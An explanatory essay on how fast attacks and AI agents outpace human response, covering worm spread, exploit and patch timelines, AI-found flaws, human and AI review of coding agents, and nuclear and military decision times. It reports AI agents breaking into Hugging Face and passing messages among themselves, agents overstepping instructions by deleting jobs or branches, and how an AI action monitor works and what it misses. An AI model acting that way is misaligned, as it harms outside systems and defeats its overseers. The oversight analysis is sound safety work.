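A computer worm spreads from each infected machine to others, so unlike the faulty files from CrowdStrike and Google, it needs no company to send it out. Slammer, which began spreading shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003, attacked computers running Microsoft's database software. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reconstructed the outbreak from traffic that reached monitored parts of the internet. In the first minute, the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds. Within ten minutes, the worm had infected more than 90 per cent of the vulnerable machines. It infected at least 75,000 in all.

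At that pace, Slammer would have grown from one machine to 75,000 in a little over 16 doublings, or less than two and a half minutes. It took longer because after about three minutes it had clogged the networks it was spreading through. It carried no destructive instructions, but the traffic alone led to cancelled flights and cash machine failures. A later journal article by the same researchers, *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), reports that the worm also disabled data-entry terminals at an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington.

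A controller that only reacts has to respond within about 1.44 doubling times, which for Slammer was 12 seconds. Åström's stricter design rule would have allowed four seconds. Many network operators responded well and were blocking the worm's traffic within an hour, since it was easy to recognise and they could stop it without disrupting much else. But an hour was more than 400 doubling times. Moore and colleagues found that the blocking relieved the networks but did not limit the spread, because nearly all the vulnerable machines were already infected.

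The same response would have come much closer to working against the Code Red worm of July 2001. The number of infected computers doubled every 37 minutes, so the limit was 53 minutes. Code Red's speed depended on how long messages took to cross the network, while Slammer's depended on how much data each connection could carry.

Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw in July 2002, six months before Slammer spread, and owners who installed it at any time in those months were protected. Wider patching would also have slowed the worm for everyone else, because Slammer chose addresses at random and so grew at a rate roughly proportional to the number of vulnerable machines. If owners had patched nine out of ten of these machines, about 7,500 would have remained vulnerable, and the doubling time would have been around 85 seconds. Even then, people would have had only two minutes to respond.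 Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against such worms had to be automatic.

### How soon attackers use a flaw

Few attacks spread as fast as Slammer, but attackers have become quicker to exploit new flaws. Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins, calculates the average time from the release of a patch to the first known attack. SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google's Mandiant* gives this average as 63 days for 2018–19, 32 days for 2021–22 and 5 days for 2023. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives an estimated −7 days for 2025, meaning that the first known attack came, on average, a week before the patch.

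The average can be negative because attackers use some flaws, called zero-days, before a patch exists. Suppose attackers use two flaws 40 and 10 days before their patches, and two others 2 and 20 days after. The average of −40, −10, 2 and 20 is −7 days. Half of these flaws had a patch before anyone attacked, so the negative average does not show that patching is pointless. A few flaws that attackers used secretly for months can also greatly lower the average.

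Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports that, in Mandiant's 2023 data on 138 flaws, attackers used 97 before a patch was available and 41 afterwards. Faster patching could not have prevented the first attacks on those 97, which were 70 per cent of the total. Attacks on the other 41 were most likely to begin within a month of the patch, and nearly all began within six months.

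A patch released after attacks begin can still prevent later ones. In 2025, at least two groups of attackers used a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software before a patch existed, and three more used it after patches came out in late July, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Organisations that the earlier groups had not reached could protect themselves from the other three by installing the patches.

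Mandiant can only include flaws that someone has seen attackers use. Its zero-day count for 2023 also excludes flaws in products that their makers no longer support, according to *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* on Google's security forum (matthewnichols, 2024). Most flaws never enter the calculation. Rapid7, another security company, found confirmed attacks on only 0.8 per cent of newly published flaws in 2025, up from less than 0.1 per cent in 2022.

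Rapid7 also measures how long flaws take to enter a catalogue of known exploited flaws kept by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. The median fell from 8.5 days to 5 and the mean from 61 days to 28.5. These figures are above zero partly because CISA lists a flaw only after it has evidence of an attack. Both companies sell protection against attackers and benefit from alarming figures, but their measurements differ enough that the shared trend is probably real.

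Attackers have shortened other steps even more. One criminal group often breaks into a network and passes the access to another, which steals or encrypts the data. Kutscher reports that the median time between the break-in and the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now prepares the second group's access in advance. A security team that investigated every minor alert within an hour would usually have acted before the handover in 2022, but almost never in 2025. Intruders also went unnoticed for longer, a median of 14 days in 2025 compared with 11 in 2024.

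### How long repair takes

The usual source for patching times is the yearly *Data Breach Investigations Report* from Verizon, an American telecoms company. According to SecurityWeek (2026), the 2026 edition found that the median time to fully patch a flaw rose from 32 days in 2024 to 43 days in 2025. Organisations fully patched only 26 per cent of the flaws in CISA's catalogue, down from 38 per cent. The 43-day median presumably covers only the flaws they finished patching, in which case the true delay is longer.

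Defenders may be patching as fast as before but facing more flaws. The number of catalogued flaws that the median organisation had to patch rose by half between 2024 and 2025. An organisation with 100 flaws in 2024 would have patched 38, and one with 150 in 2025 would have patched 39. This calculation is rough because it combines a median with an overall percentage. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* (2026) makes a similar point by comparison with an economy in which prices rise but output does not.

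Much of the patching data came from Qualys, a company that scans its customers' computers for flaws. Qualys's *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes more than a billion anonymised records collected over four editions. Organisations that do not scan their machines are missing from the data, and they probably patch more slowly. The sample also covers only flaws that attackers are known to use, which most organisations try to patch first.

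These delays have become more dangerous. IT Brew's *By the numbers*, citing the same Verizon study, reports that 31 per cent of data breaches between October 2024 and November 2025 began with an exploited flaw. For the first time, attackers got in this way more often than by misusing passwords and other credentials.

CISA has responded by shortening the deadlines for American federal agencies to repair the most urgent flaws. Its 2021 directive required agencies to patch catalogued flaws within set periods and report their progress, but did not penalise them for being late, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. On 10 June 2026 CISA (2026) replaced it with a directive that sets the shorter deadlines and lets agencies postpone less urgent repairs. A flaw's urgency depends on whether the machine is exposed to the internet, whether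 attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack and how much damage it would do. CISA cited AI's effect on the number of flaws and the speed of attacks as a reason for the change, according to Inside Privacy.

Agencies now have three days to fix the most dangerous flaws. CyberScoop (2026) reports that at one large agency only 1 per cent of flaws fell into this group, while 60 per cent could wait for the next system upgrade. The deadline is therefore more realistic than it seems, because an agency can finish a few repairs quickly if it stops hurrying the rest. A quick repair does not stop an attack that came before the patch, so agencies must also check whether someone has already broken in. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for the US government, is making matching rules mandatory by 7 December.

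### AI's growing skill at cyber tasks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, measures the length of the cybersecurity tasks a model can complete by itself, based on the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Over a year, the first rate multiplies task length by about 2.8 and the second by about 5.9. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that the February estimate requires a model to succeed 80 per cent of the time and limits it to 2.5 million tokens.

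Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, performed well above both trends. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) cautions that it is unclear whether these results mark the start of a faster trend. They could equally come from a single jump.

An independent study found a similar trend. Lyptus Research, an AI safety group, tested models on attack tasks, with ten security professionals taking part in the study. It found that AI offensive cyber capabilities had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* (2026). The best models tested succeeded half the time on tasks that take experts about three hours.

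Test results do not show how much attackers gain in practice. Kutscher reports that attackers used AI in 2025, but he does not consider that year's breaches the direct result of AI. He attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to ordinary human and organisational failures. His data ends before July 2026, when AI agents broke into the company Hugging Face.

### Thousands of flaws and hundreds of fixes

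In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, in which about 50 organisations used Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own software before attackers had similar models. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Companies depend heavily on such software, but its maintainers are often volunteers.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in a month. The company concluded that the speed of verifying and repairing flaws, rather than the speed of finding them, now limits progress. The open-source results support this. The table combines Anthropic's May figures, some of which Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, passed on to a security mailing list, with the November figures from Anthropic (2026):

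| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Anthropic's models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |

Between the two dates, the models found about 91 possible flaws a day, Anthropic and its contractors reported 21 a day, and maintainers patched three. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to patch the flaws already reported to them, even if no more arrived. The pace may improve, since patches come later than reports. Anthropic also probably misses some patches that maintainers release without an announcement. But a patch in the project's code only protects users once they install it.

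The first queue forms before maintainers hear of a flaw. Six outside security firms reproduce each finding, judge how serious it is and write a report. By November they had reviewed 6,376 findings, about a sixth of the total, and confirmed 94 per cent of them. But only 1,862 of the 6,009 confirmed findings had gone to maintainers. Anthropic sent another 3,225 directly, so almost two thirds of the reports that maintainers received had not been independently checked and may have contained errors.

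Outsiders have questioned Anthropic's numbers. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found the low number of patches suspicious and objected that Anthropic had not released enough detail for anyone to check its claims. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, while the company's summary gives 629. In the two months to November, the models added nearly 12,000 findings, but the ledger gained 15 fixes. The ledger also marked more than 1,600 findings as duplicates and 419 as withdrawn.

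The count of 217 is probably too low. VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, itself traced 442 entries in the public CVE catalogue to Anthropic's work, and a flaw often gets an entry when its patch comes out. Even if the figure of 629 is right, maintainers had patched only one reported flaw in eight.

### What maintainers can absorb

Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview take two weeks to patch on average, according to Anthropic, and some maintainers have asked the company to send reports more slowly. Tom's Hardware's *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* describes a survey of 23 critical open-source projects, 11 of which had only one or two maintainers.

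OpenSSL provides encryption for much of the internet. Its security team used to receive about nine reports and enquiries a month and now receives about 70, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (2026). If each took one person half a day, the monthly workload would have grown from about 4.5 working days to about 35, more than a month contains. The response delay was fixed in the feedback equation, but in a queue every unread report lengthens the delay for the reports behind it.

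Bad reports take up time that maintainers need for good ones. The project behind the data-transfer tool curl stopped paying for reports in January 2026 after receiving a flood of worthless ones written with AI. The quality then improved, but the volume kept growing. In May, Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, called its private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws.

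In October Anthropic launched a scanning service that leaves more of the checking to participating maintainers. VulnCheck reports that curl's maintainers rejected 19 of the service's 34 published reports, accepted six as minor flaws and had nine left to assess. That acceptance rate is far below the 94 per cent that outside firms confirmed. One project is a small sample, and the two groups also use different criteria. The outside firms count a bug as valid if it is real, even if someone has already reported it or the maintainers see no reason to fix it.

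Anthropic's findings have put less strain on the public catalogue, mainly because so few of them have reached it. The catalogue published 93,450 entries between January and early November 2026, or about 300 a day, and Anthropic's 442 made up less than half a per cent. Organisations still have to work out which of the roughly 300 flaws published each day affect their own machines.

### Whether AI favours defenders

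Many security specialists hope that AI will eventually help defenders more than attackers. Developers can use it to find and remove flaws before they release their code, which would help prevent the zero-day attacks that fast patching cannot. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier model.

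Companies can repair code faster when they own it. Anthropic reports that business customers used another of its models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, about 100 a day, compared with three a day in its open-source work. It attributes the difference largely to companies being able to change their own programs without waiting for a volunteer. The comparison is uneven because Anthropic did not say how serious the 2,100 flaws were, but it shows that repair need not be as slow as it is in open-source projects.

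Attackers have so far made little use of the flaws that Anthropic found. VulnCheck knows of attacks on only two of the 442. That is reassuring about the published flaws, most of which probably had patches, but it is weaker evidence about the thousands still waiting, because an attack on an unpublished flaw is harder to recognise. The duplicates suggest that several defenders with similar tools keep finding the same flaws. Attackers with such tools can probably find them too, so a flaw is unlikely to stay secret while it waits in a queue.

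Writing a patch is also only part of the delay. If it takes two weeks, as Anthropic reports, and installation takes 43 days, Verizon's median, the total is 57 days. An AI that wrote perfect patches instantly would shorten this by only about a quarter. The two figures describe different sets of flaws, but installation would have to be about three times as fast before writing the patch took longer.

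Disclosure rules leave little time for slow installation. By convention, researchers publish the details of a flaw 90 days after finding it, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner, to give users time to update. The median installation takes 43 days, so about half of the installations that organisations eventually complete would finish at most two days before the details come out, or after.

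Installing a patch takes weeks partly because organisations test it or install it in stages, to avoid a failure like CrowdStrike's. They also have to find a time when they can restart systems that people are using. A hospital, for example, cannot switch off its patient records in the middle of a working day.

Repairing older software takes another step, because a patch for the newest version often does not fit the one in use. Red Hat, which supplies open-source software to businesses, has set up a service called Lightwell with its parent company IBM to adapt patches for older versions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that Lightwell has fixed more than 400 flaws since June and is backed by $5 billion of investment and 20,000 engineers. Gunnar Hellekson, who runs Lightwell, says that finding the flaws is "only half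 the battle" and that the real work is fitting the fixes into running systems.

Some equipment will never get a patch because its maker has stopped supporting it or no longer exists. AI can find flaws in these devices as easily as in new ones, and their owners usually have to disconnect them, shield them from the rest of the network or replace them.

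## Human review of fast AI agents

AI agents can write software largely by themselves, editing files and running commands over many steps. A common safeguard is for a person to approve their work. This catches mistakes only if the person has time to understand what the agent proposes and is willing to refuse it. When agents work much faster than people read, approval tends to become a formality, although people seem to be more critical when they make fewer, larger decisions.

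### Watching a machine that rarely fails

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Automation takes over the routine work and leaves a person to watch for failures and step in. But people lose the skill to do work they seldom do, and they lose track of what is going on when they only watch. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies her argument to AI agents and concludes that the more an automated system can do, the harder it is for a person to intervene reliably.

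It is also hard to keep watching for occasional events. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer move round a dial in regular steps and report the occasional double step. They missed more of these as the session went on. The driver of a partly automated car has a similar task but must also respond quickly. The car may drive without trouble for hours and then signal the driver to take over. At 108 kilometres an hour, it covers another 30 metres for every second the driver spends looking up, working out what is wrong and taking the wheel. A driver who was already steering would have done most of that beforehand.

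People who supervise AI agents review many actions, nearly all of them harmless. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask its users for permission before running most commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission request was for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. About 17 per cent refused when the command came early in a session, but about 5 per cent did after 50 or more requests.

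Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. Those who got through 50 requests may have been hastier from the start. The testers' own projects were also not at risk. Anthropic published the result to justify replacing most permission requests with an automatic check, so it benefits from a low figure. Even so, 13.6 per cent is very low for people who knew they were being evaluated.

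In everyday use, people approve almost everything. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an approval rate of 93 per cent, and the company's August 2026 figure is 97 per cent. These rates alone are weak evidence of careless review, because if one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9 per cent. The experiment is better evidence because the researchers knew which command the testers should have refused.

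Many users stop reviewing commands altogether. New users let Claude Code run commands without asking for approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. By about 750 sessions, the share exceeds 40 per cent, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*. Anthropic attributes the rise to growing trust, which may be justified, but people who are tired of approving commands would do the same.

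### How much one person can review

If a reviewer needs two minutes to understand a proposed action and decide on it, she can handle 240 in an eight-hour day without breaks. If a company's agents propose 5,000 actions a day, she can review 4.8 per cent of them. To look at them all, she would have to spend less than six seconds on each, enough time to read about 23 words at average speed. Giving each action two minutes would take 21 reviewers, or 42 if the agents became twice as fast.

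A company can make its AI agents wait for human approval, but then they work no faster than the reviewers. If it lets them act without waiting, reviewers check most actions afterward or not at all.

Checking a random sample can reveal that the agents have a problem, but it will not prevent most of the harm. If 1 per cent of the 5,000 actions are harmful, there are 50 of them. A reviewer who checks 240 actions and never makes a mistake has about a 91 per cent chance of finding at least one harmful action, but she can expect to find only two or three.

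### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. It measured output in pull requests, proposed changes to a program that colleagues can review before someone merges them into the main code. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

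Total volume grew even more, to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people acting as reviewers grew only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many changes to deal with. The company coped mainly by handing review over to software:

| Share of proposed changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
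| An AI tool reviewed it | 19% | 84% |
| Someone merged it | 91% | 85% |

The percentages understate the shift because the total number of changes was growing. For every 100 changes in early 2025, there were 310 later. If the table's figures apply to the same periods, the number that received a written comment from a person rose from 39 to about 65, and the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

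The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. A reviewer may read a change carefully and still say nothing, so the records cannot show how many of these approvals were formalities.

Even so, the share of changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That seems fair, because if human review had been catching many obvious faults, those faults should have started to show within months, unless the AI reviewers caught them instead.

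The evidence does not show whether quality fell more slowly. The researchers estimate that reversals per developer rose to 1.4 times their earlier number, while all changes rose to 1.8 times. If 2 in every 100 changes had been reversals before, there would be 2.8 in every 180 afterwards. The share would fall from 2 to about 1.6 per cent, even though developers had more mistakes to undo.

A reversal also requires someone to notice the fault, which is less likely when fewer people read the code. Some faults stay hidden for years, as Knight Capital's broken share counter did from 2005 to 2012. Code can also work correctly but be so hard to understand that later changes become slow and risky, which reversal rates do not measure.

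The company gave its developers unlimited access to AI tools, so its experience may not be typical, but a study of open-source AI projects found a similar pattern. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, compared early 2024 with the period from late 2025 to mid-2026. Regular contributors submitted a median of 183 per cent more code. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36 per cent of the earlier rate for changes with traces of AI use, and to 46 per cent for the rest. Reviewers would produce roughly these rates if they wrote about as many comments as before, or slightly more, on nearly three times as much code.

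The same study looked separately at 42 accounts that used automation to submit very large numbers of changes. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024, but the share later fell below 30 per cent. In projects that were active throughout, it fell less, to about 40 per cent.

*On Autopilot* (2026) found that most open-source changes made by a person working with AI closed without any explicit review. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development* (2026) found that changes from four of the five agents studied drew more comments on average than human ones. A study by He and colleagues similarly found that AI-written changes received about 9 per cent more human comments than comparable ones and took about 20 per cent longer from first review to merging. The problem seems to be more that people review a shrinking share of AI's work than that they review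 it carelessly.

### Does overseeing wear down the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues make the stronger claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". In the short run, people tire after a long series of approvals and start to rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. Over months, people who hand over their work to an agent get less practice at the skills they need to judge its work. People learning a new task with an agent may never acquire those skills.

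The evidence for fatigue is better than the evidence for lost skill. The fall from 17 to 5 per cent in Anthropic's experiment is consistent with fatigue, and rest may well reverse it. For lost skill, Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments in which developers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar programming library understood it less well. These experiments show that AI can hinder learning, but not that experienced reviewers forget what they know.

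Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train AI systems on people's approvals. If tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training on their decisions will produce output that sounds more confident and is easier to skim, which makes careful review even less likely. The mechanism is plausible, but theirs is a position paper and does not measure the loop.

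People learned how far to trust search engines, and one objection is that they will adapt to agents too. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent is already acting and the user has to follow a plan with many steps. They recommend breaks, rotation between tasks and regular work without AI. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them. This test is especially useful because it measures attention directly, unlike approval rates.

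### The Hugging Face breach

According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, between 11 and 13 July 2026. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) dates their first entry to 9 July. Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*, and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July, linked it to the breach on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. METR, a research institute that evaluates AI models, later found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face and about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according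 to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). One person spending two minutes on each message or file would have needed more than 290 working days to review them all.

### Fewer and larger decisions

Claude Code's users reject 3 per cent of requests to run a command, but 39 per cent of the plans it presents before starting work. Plans probably contain more to disagree with, so closer attention from users is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Users can also tell whether a plan is what they wanted, while judging a single command often requires knowing the twenty before it.

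Larger decisions also make better use of the reviewer's time. She could make 24 twenty-minute decisions instead of 240 two-minute ones and see how the parts of each task fit together. Armies face a similar choice when officers approve targets that software proposes.

It is difficult to decide which changes a reviewer can safely skip. Some open-source projects already choose by apparent risk, according to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026). Among projects that merge some changes without review, 69 per cent of agents' changes to tests go in unreviewed, compared with 25 per cent of their bug fixes. A bad test does not break the product, so this seems sensible, but a test that passes when it should fail can hide a fault in later code from reviewers who rely on tests.

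Approving a plan also does not guarantee that the agent will follow it. An employee at Anthropic once asked an agent to cancel a job. The agent picked the job with the closest matching name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else. The request was reasonable, but the agent's later choice of which job to delete was dangerous.

Bodkin and colleagues propose reviewing people's understanding instead of individual changes. Outside auditors would choose an important piece of work at an AI company and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they could not, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work. To have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure, auditors would need to check 17 randomly chosen projects if a quarter of the company's projects would fail, or 90 if only one in twenty would. Staff would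 have good reason to cram before an audit, so Bodkin and colleagues propose giving short notice. No AI company has tried this yet.

### Actions that can be undone

Another way to cope with slow reviewers is to let agents act freely only where someone can reverse the result. Programmers keep earlier versions of their files, so an agent's bad edit usually does little harm if a person finds it the next day. For this reason, Claude Code's automatic mode lets the agent edit files inside a project without a check. A slow review then matters much less, provided nothing else has come to depend on the mistake.

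Undoing an agent's actions works best when the harm does not spread. Nobody can take back a password that an agent has published, and a company can restore a deleted database only if it has a backup. Even reversible actions can be costly in large numbers. Knight Capital could sell the shares it had bought by mistake, but only at a heavy loss.

People also cannot always tell beforehand whether an action can be undone. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (outdated versions of a project). The agent began deleting the shared copies on a remote server, but the user may have meant only the ones on her own computer.

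A company can enforce the limit by running agents in a sandbox, a closed environment without access to anything valuable. But Anthropic notes that sandboxes take a lot of upkeep, because someone has to configure each new ability, and that network access breaks the isolation. The agent also becomes less useful, because it has to leave steps such as sending an email, placing an order or releasing a program to a person, who may become the bottleneck again.

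### AI reviewing AI

Only software can read everything that fast agents produce. Claude Code's automatic mode uses a second AI model, which sees the user's instructions and the agent's proposed actions. It does not see the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot talk it into approving something. The check has two stages:

1. A quick filter looks at each risky type of action and blocks anything doubtful. In Anthropic's tests it wrongly stopped 8.5 per cent of harmless actions.
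2. The model then reasons at greater length about the blocked actions and releases most of the harmless ones, which cuts the false alarms to 0.4 per cent.

In return, the full check missed 17 per cent of the actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. Anthropic had only 52 such cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action.

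With 50 harmful actions among the 5,000 taken each day, these rates would mean blocking about 41 harmful actions and 20 harmless ones. One reviewer could spend nearly eight minutes on each blocked action. Eight or nine harmful actions would get through, compared with about 47 if a person checked a random 240 actions instead.

The automatic check also did much better than the paid testers, blocking 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89 per cent). Evidence from real use is weaker, because users chose between manual approval and automatic mode themselves, and an AI model graded the harm. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in automatic mode.

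The main objection to AI review is that AI systems may share blind spots. Suppose an agent makes a serious error in one action out of 100 and an AI reviewer misses a tenth of these errors. One action in 1,000 then contains a serious error that goes unnoticed. A second reviewer that also misses a tenth reduces this to one in 10,000, but only if the two reviewers' misses are independent. If both miss the same errors, the second reviewer adds nothing. Models trained on similar data, or copies of a single model, may well misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way.

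In Anthropic's experiment, the commands that the automatic check missed were evidently harder for people to catch too. The testers caught about 15 per cent of the commands that the check blocked, but only 6 of the 116 (5 per cent) that it missed. Having both review every command would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943. Two similar AI models could miss even more of the same commands, but the experiment did not test that.

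*Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden* (2026) offers some indirect evidence about AI reviewing AI. Among changes reviewed by GitHub's Copilot, those written by bots were about 21 per cent less likely than the rest to be merged at any given time, so AI review evidently does not ensure that a bot's work will be merged. The lower merge rate is weak evidence about shared errors, however, because a merged change could contain a fault that both the bot and the reviewer missed.

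Bodkin and colleagues argue that AI review should not replace human understanding until someone has shown that it is adequate. That standard is demanding, since human review often fails too. A company can partly meet it by using reviewers built on different models and planting errors of the kind its agents actually make. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. At 5,000 actions a day, users will have time to do so only if they leave the review of most other actions to software.

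## Nuclear warnings and military targeting

Armed forces also ask people to approve recommendations from fast machines, and mistakes can kill hundreds of people or, in a nuclear war, many millions. The missile's flight time limits how long people have to respond to a nuclear warning, while commanders usually decide how quickly their officers must choose targets for air strikes.

### The time budget of a nuclear alert

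Sandberg says a nuclear missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Moscow and Washington and about five between Islamabad and Delhi. He cites no source, but a simple calculation roughly supports the second figure. Ignoring air resistance and the time the engine burns, a missile that uses the least energy to cover a short distance R takes √(2R/g) seconds, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. That gives a little over six minutes for the roughly 680 kilometres between Islamabad and Delhi, and a missile on a flatter path can arrive sooner.

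An American president would have much less than half an hour to decide how to respond to a Russian attack. The procedure is partly secret and published estimates vary, so the times in this example are only illustrative:

1. Satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines after about one minute.
2. Officers at a warning centre spend four minutes checking whether the signal is real and where the missiles are heading.
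3. Staff take five minutes to reach the president, connect senior advisers and explain the options.
4. The president decides.
5. Staff confirm the president's identity and send the order, and crews launch their missiles before the incoming warheads arrive. This takes eight minutes, including a safety margin.

The other steps take 18 minutes in total, which leaves 12 for the decision. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that he would have had only six minutes to decide. A missile from a submarine near the American coast might arrive in 15 minutes, before staff could finish the other steps. A missile fired between Islamabad and Delhi would land at about the time officers finished checking the first signal.

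The deadline is partly a policy choice, because it applies only if the president wants to launch land-based missiles before the attack destroys them. American submarines at sea would survive and could retaliate hours or days later. Supporters of early launch argue that it deters an enemy who might otherwise hope to destroy the missiles in their silos. Critics reply that a president who launched on a false warning would start a nuclear war.

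### The false alarms of 1979 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks, displayed data from a training exercise as if it were a massive Soviet attack. Several command centres received the same false data, so their matching screens were not independent confirmation. Fighter aircraft took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president. Officers then checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and ended the alert after about six minutes.

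Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a warning centre near Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reported a false alarm because he reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles, he distrusted the new satellite system, and ground radar showed nothing. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the alerts.

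Much of this account comes from Petrov's later interviews, in which he said he had been only about half sure. He had no authority to launch missiles, and his superiors might also have doubted the warning.

In both cases, people used the available minutes to look for evidence that did not depend on the system that raised the alarm. To see why this helps, suppose the odds of an attack on a given night are 1 to 100,000, and the satellites raise a false alarm on one night in 1,000. An alarm increases the odds of a real attack to about 1 to 100. If ground radar would miss a real attack only one time in 100, an empty radar screen lowers the odds to about 1 to 10,000.

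Radar cannot detect missiles until they rise above the horizon, so a faster computer would not have provided this evidence sooner. An automatic response to the first signal would have come before the evidence was available.

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile, which crashed in Pakistan a few minutes later. Pakistan's air force tracked it but did not retaliate, and India admitted the mistake two days later. Pakistan's restraint offers only some reassurance, because the accident happened at a fairly calm time and the missile killed nobody.

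### Twenty seconds for a target in Gaza

The best-known dispute about how long officers take to approve targets concerns Lavender, a program the Israeli army used in Gaza. *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by +972 Magazine and the news site Local Call, draws on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the program rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely each person was to be a militant. In the first weeks of the war that began in October 2023, it marked as many as 37,000 people, most of them as junior members of armed groups.

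One senior officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and approved dozens a day. He checked only that the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their military wings. Approval to bomb still depended on an assessment of the likely harm to civilians.

According to the officers, the army stopped requiring closer checks about two weeks into the war, after a sample of several hundred targets suggested that Lavender was right 90 per cent of the time. If that rate held for all 37,000, about 3,700 were not militants. The error rate may well have been higher at times, because officers lowered the rating threshold on days when they ran out of targets. Checking the target's sex could not reveal that Lavender had marked a man by mistake.

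The army could have spent longer reviewing each target. Reviewing 37,000 targets for 20 minutes each would take about 12,300 hours, or a little over 15 eight-hour days for 100 officers. One intelligence officer defended the short checks by saying that junior militants were not worth the manpower.

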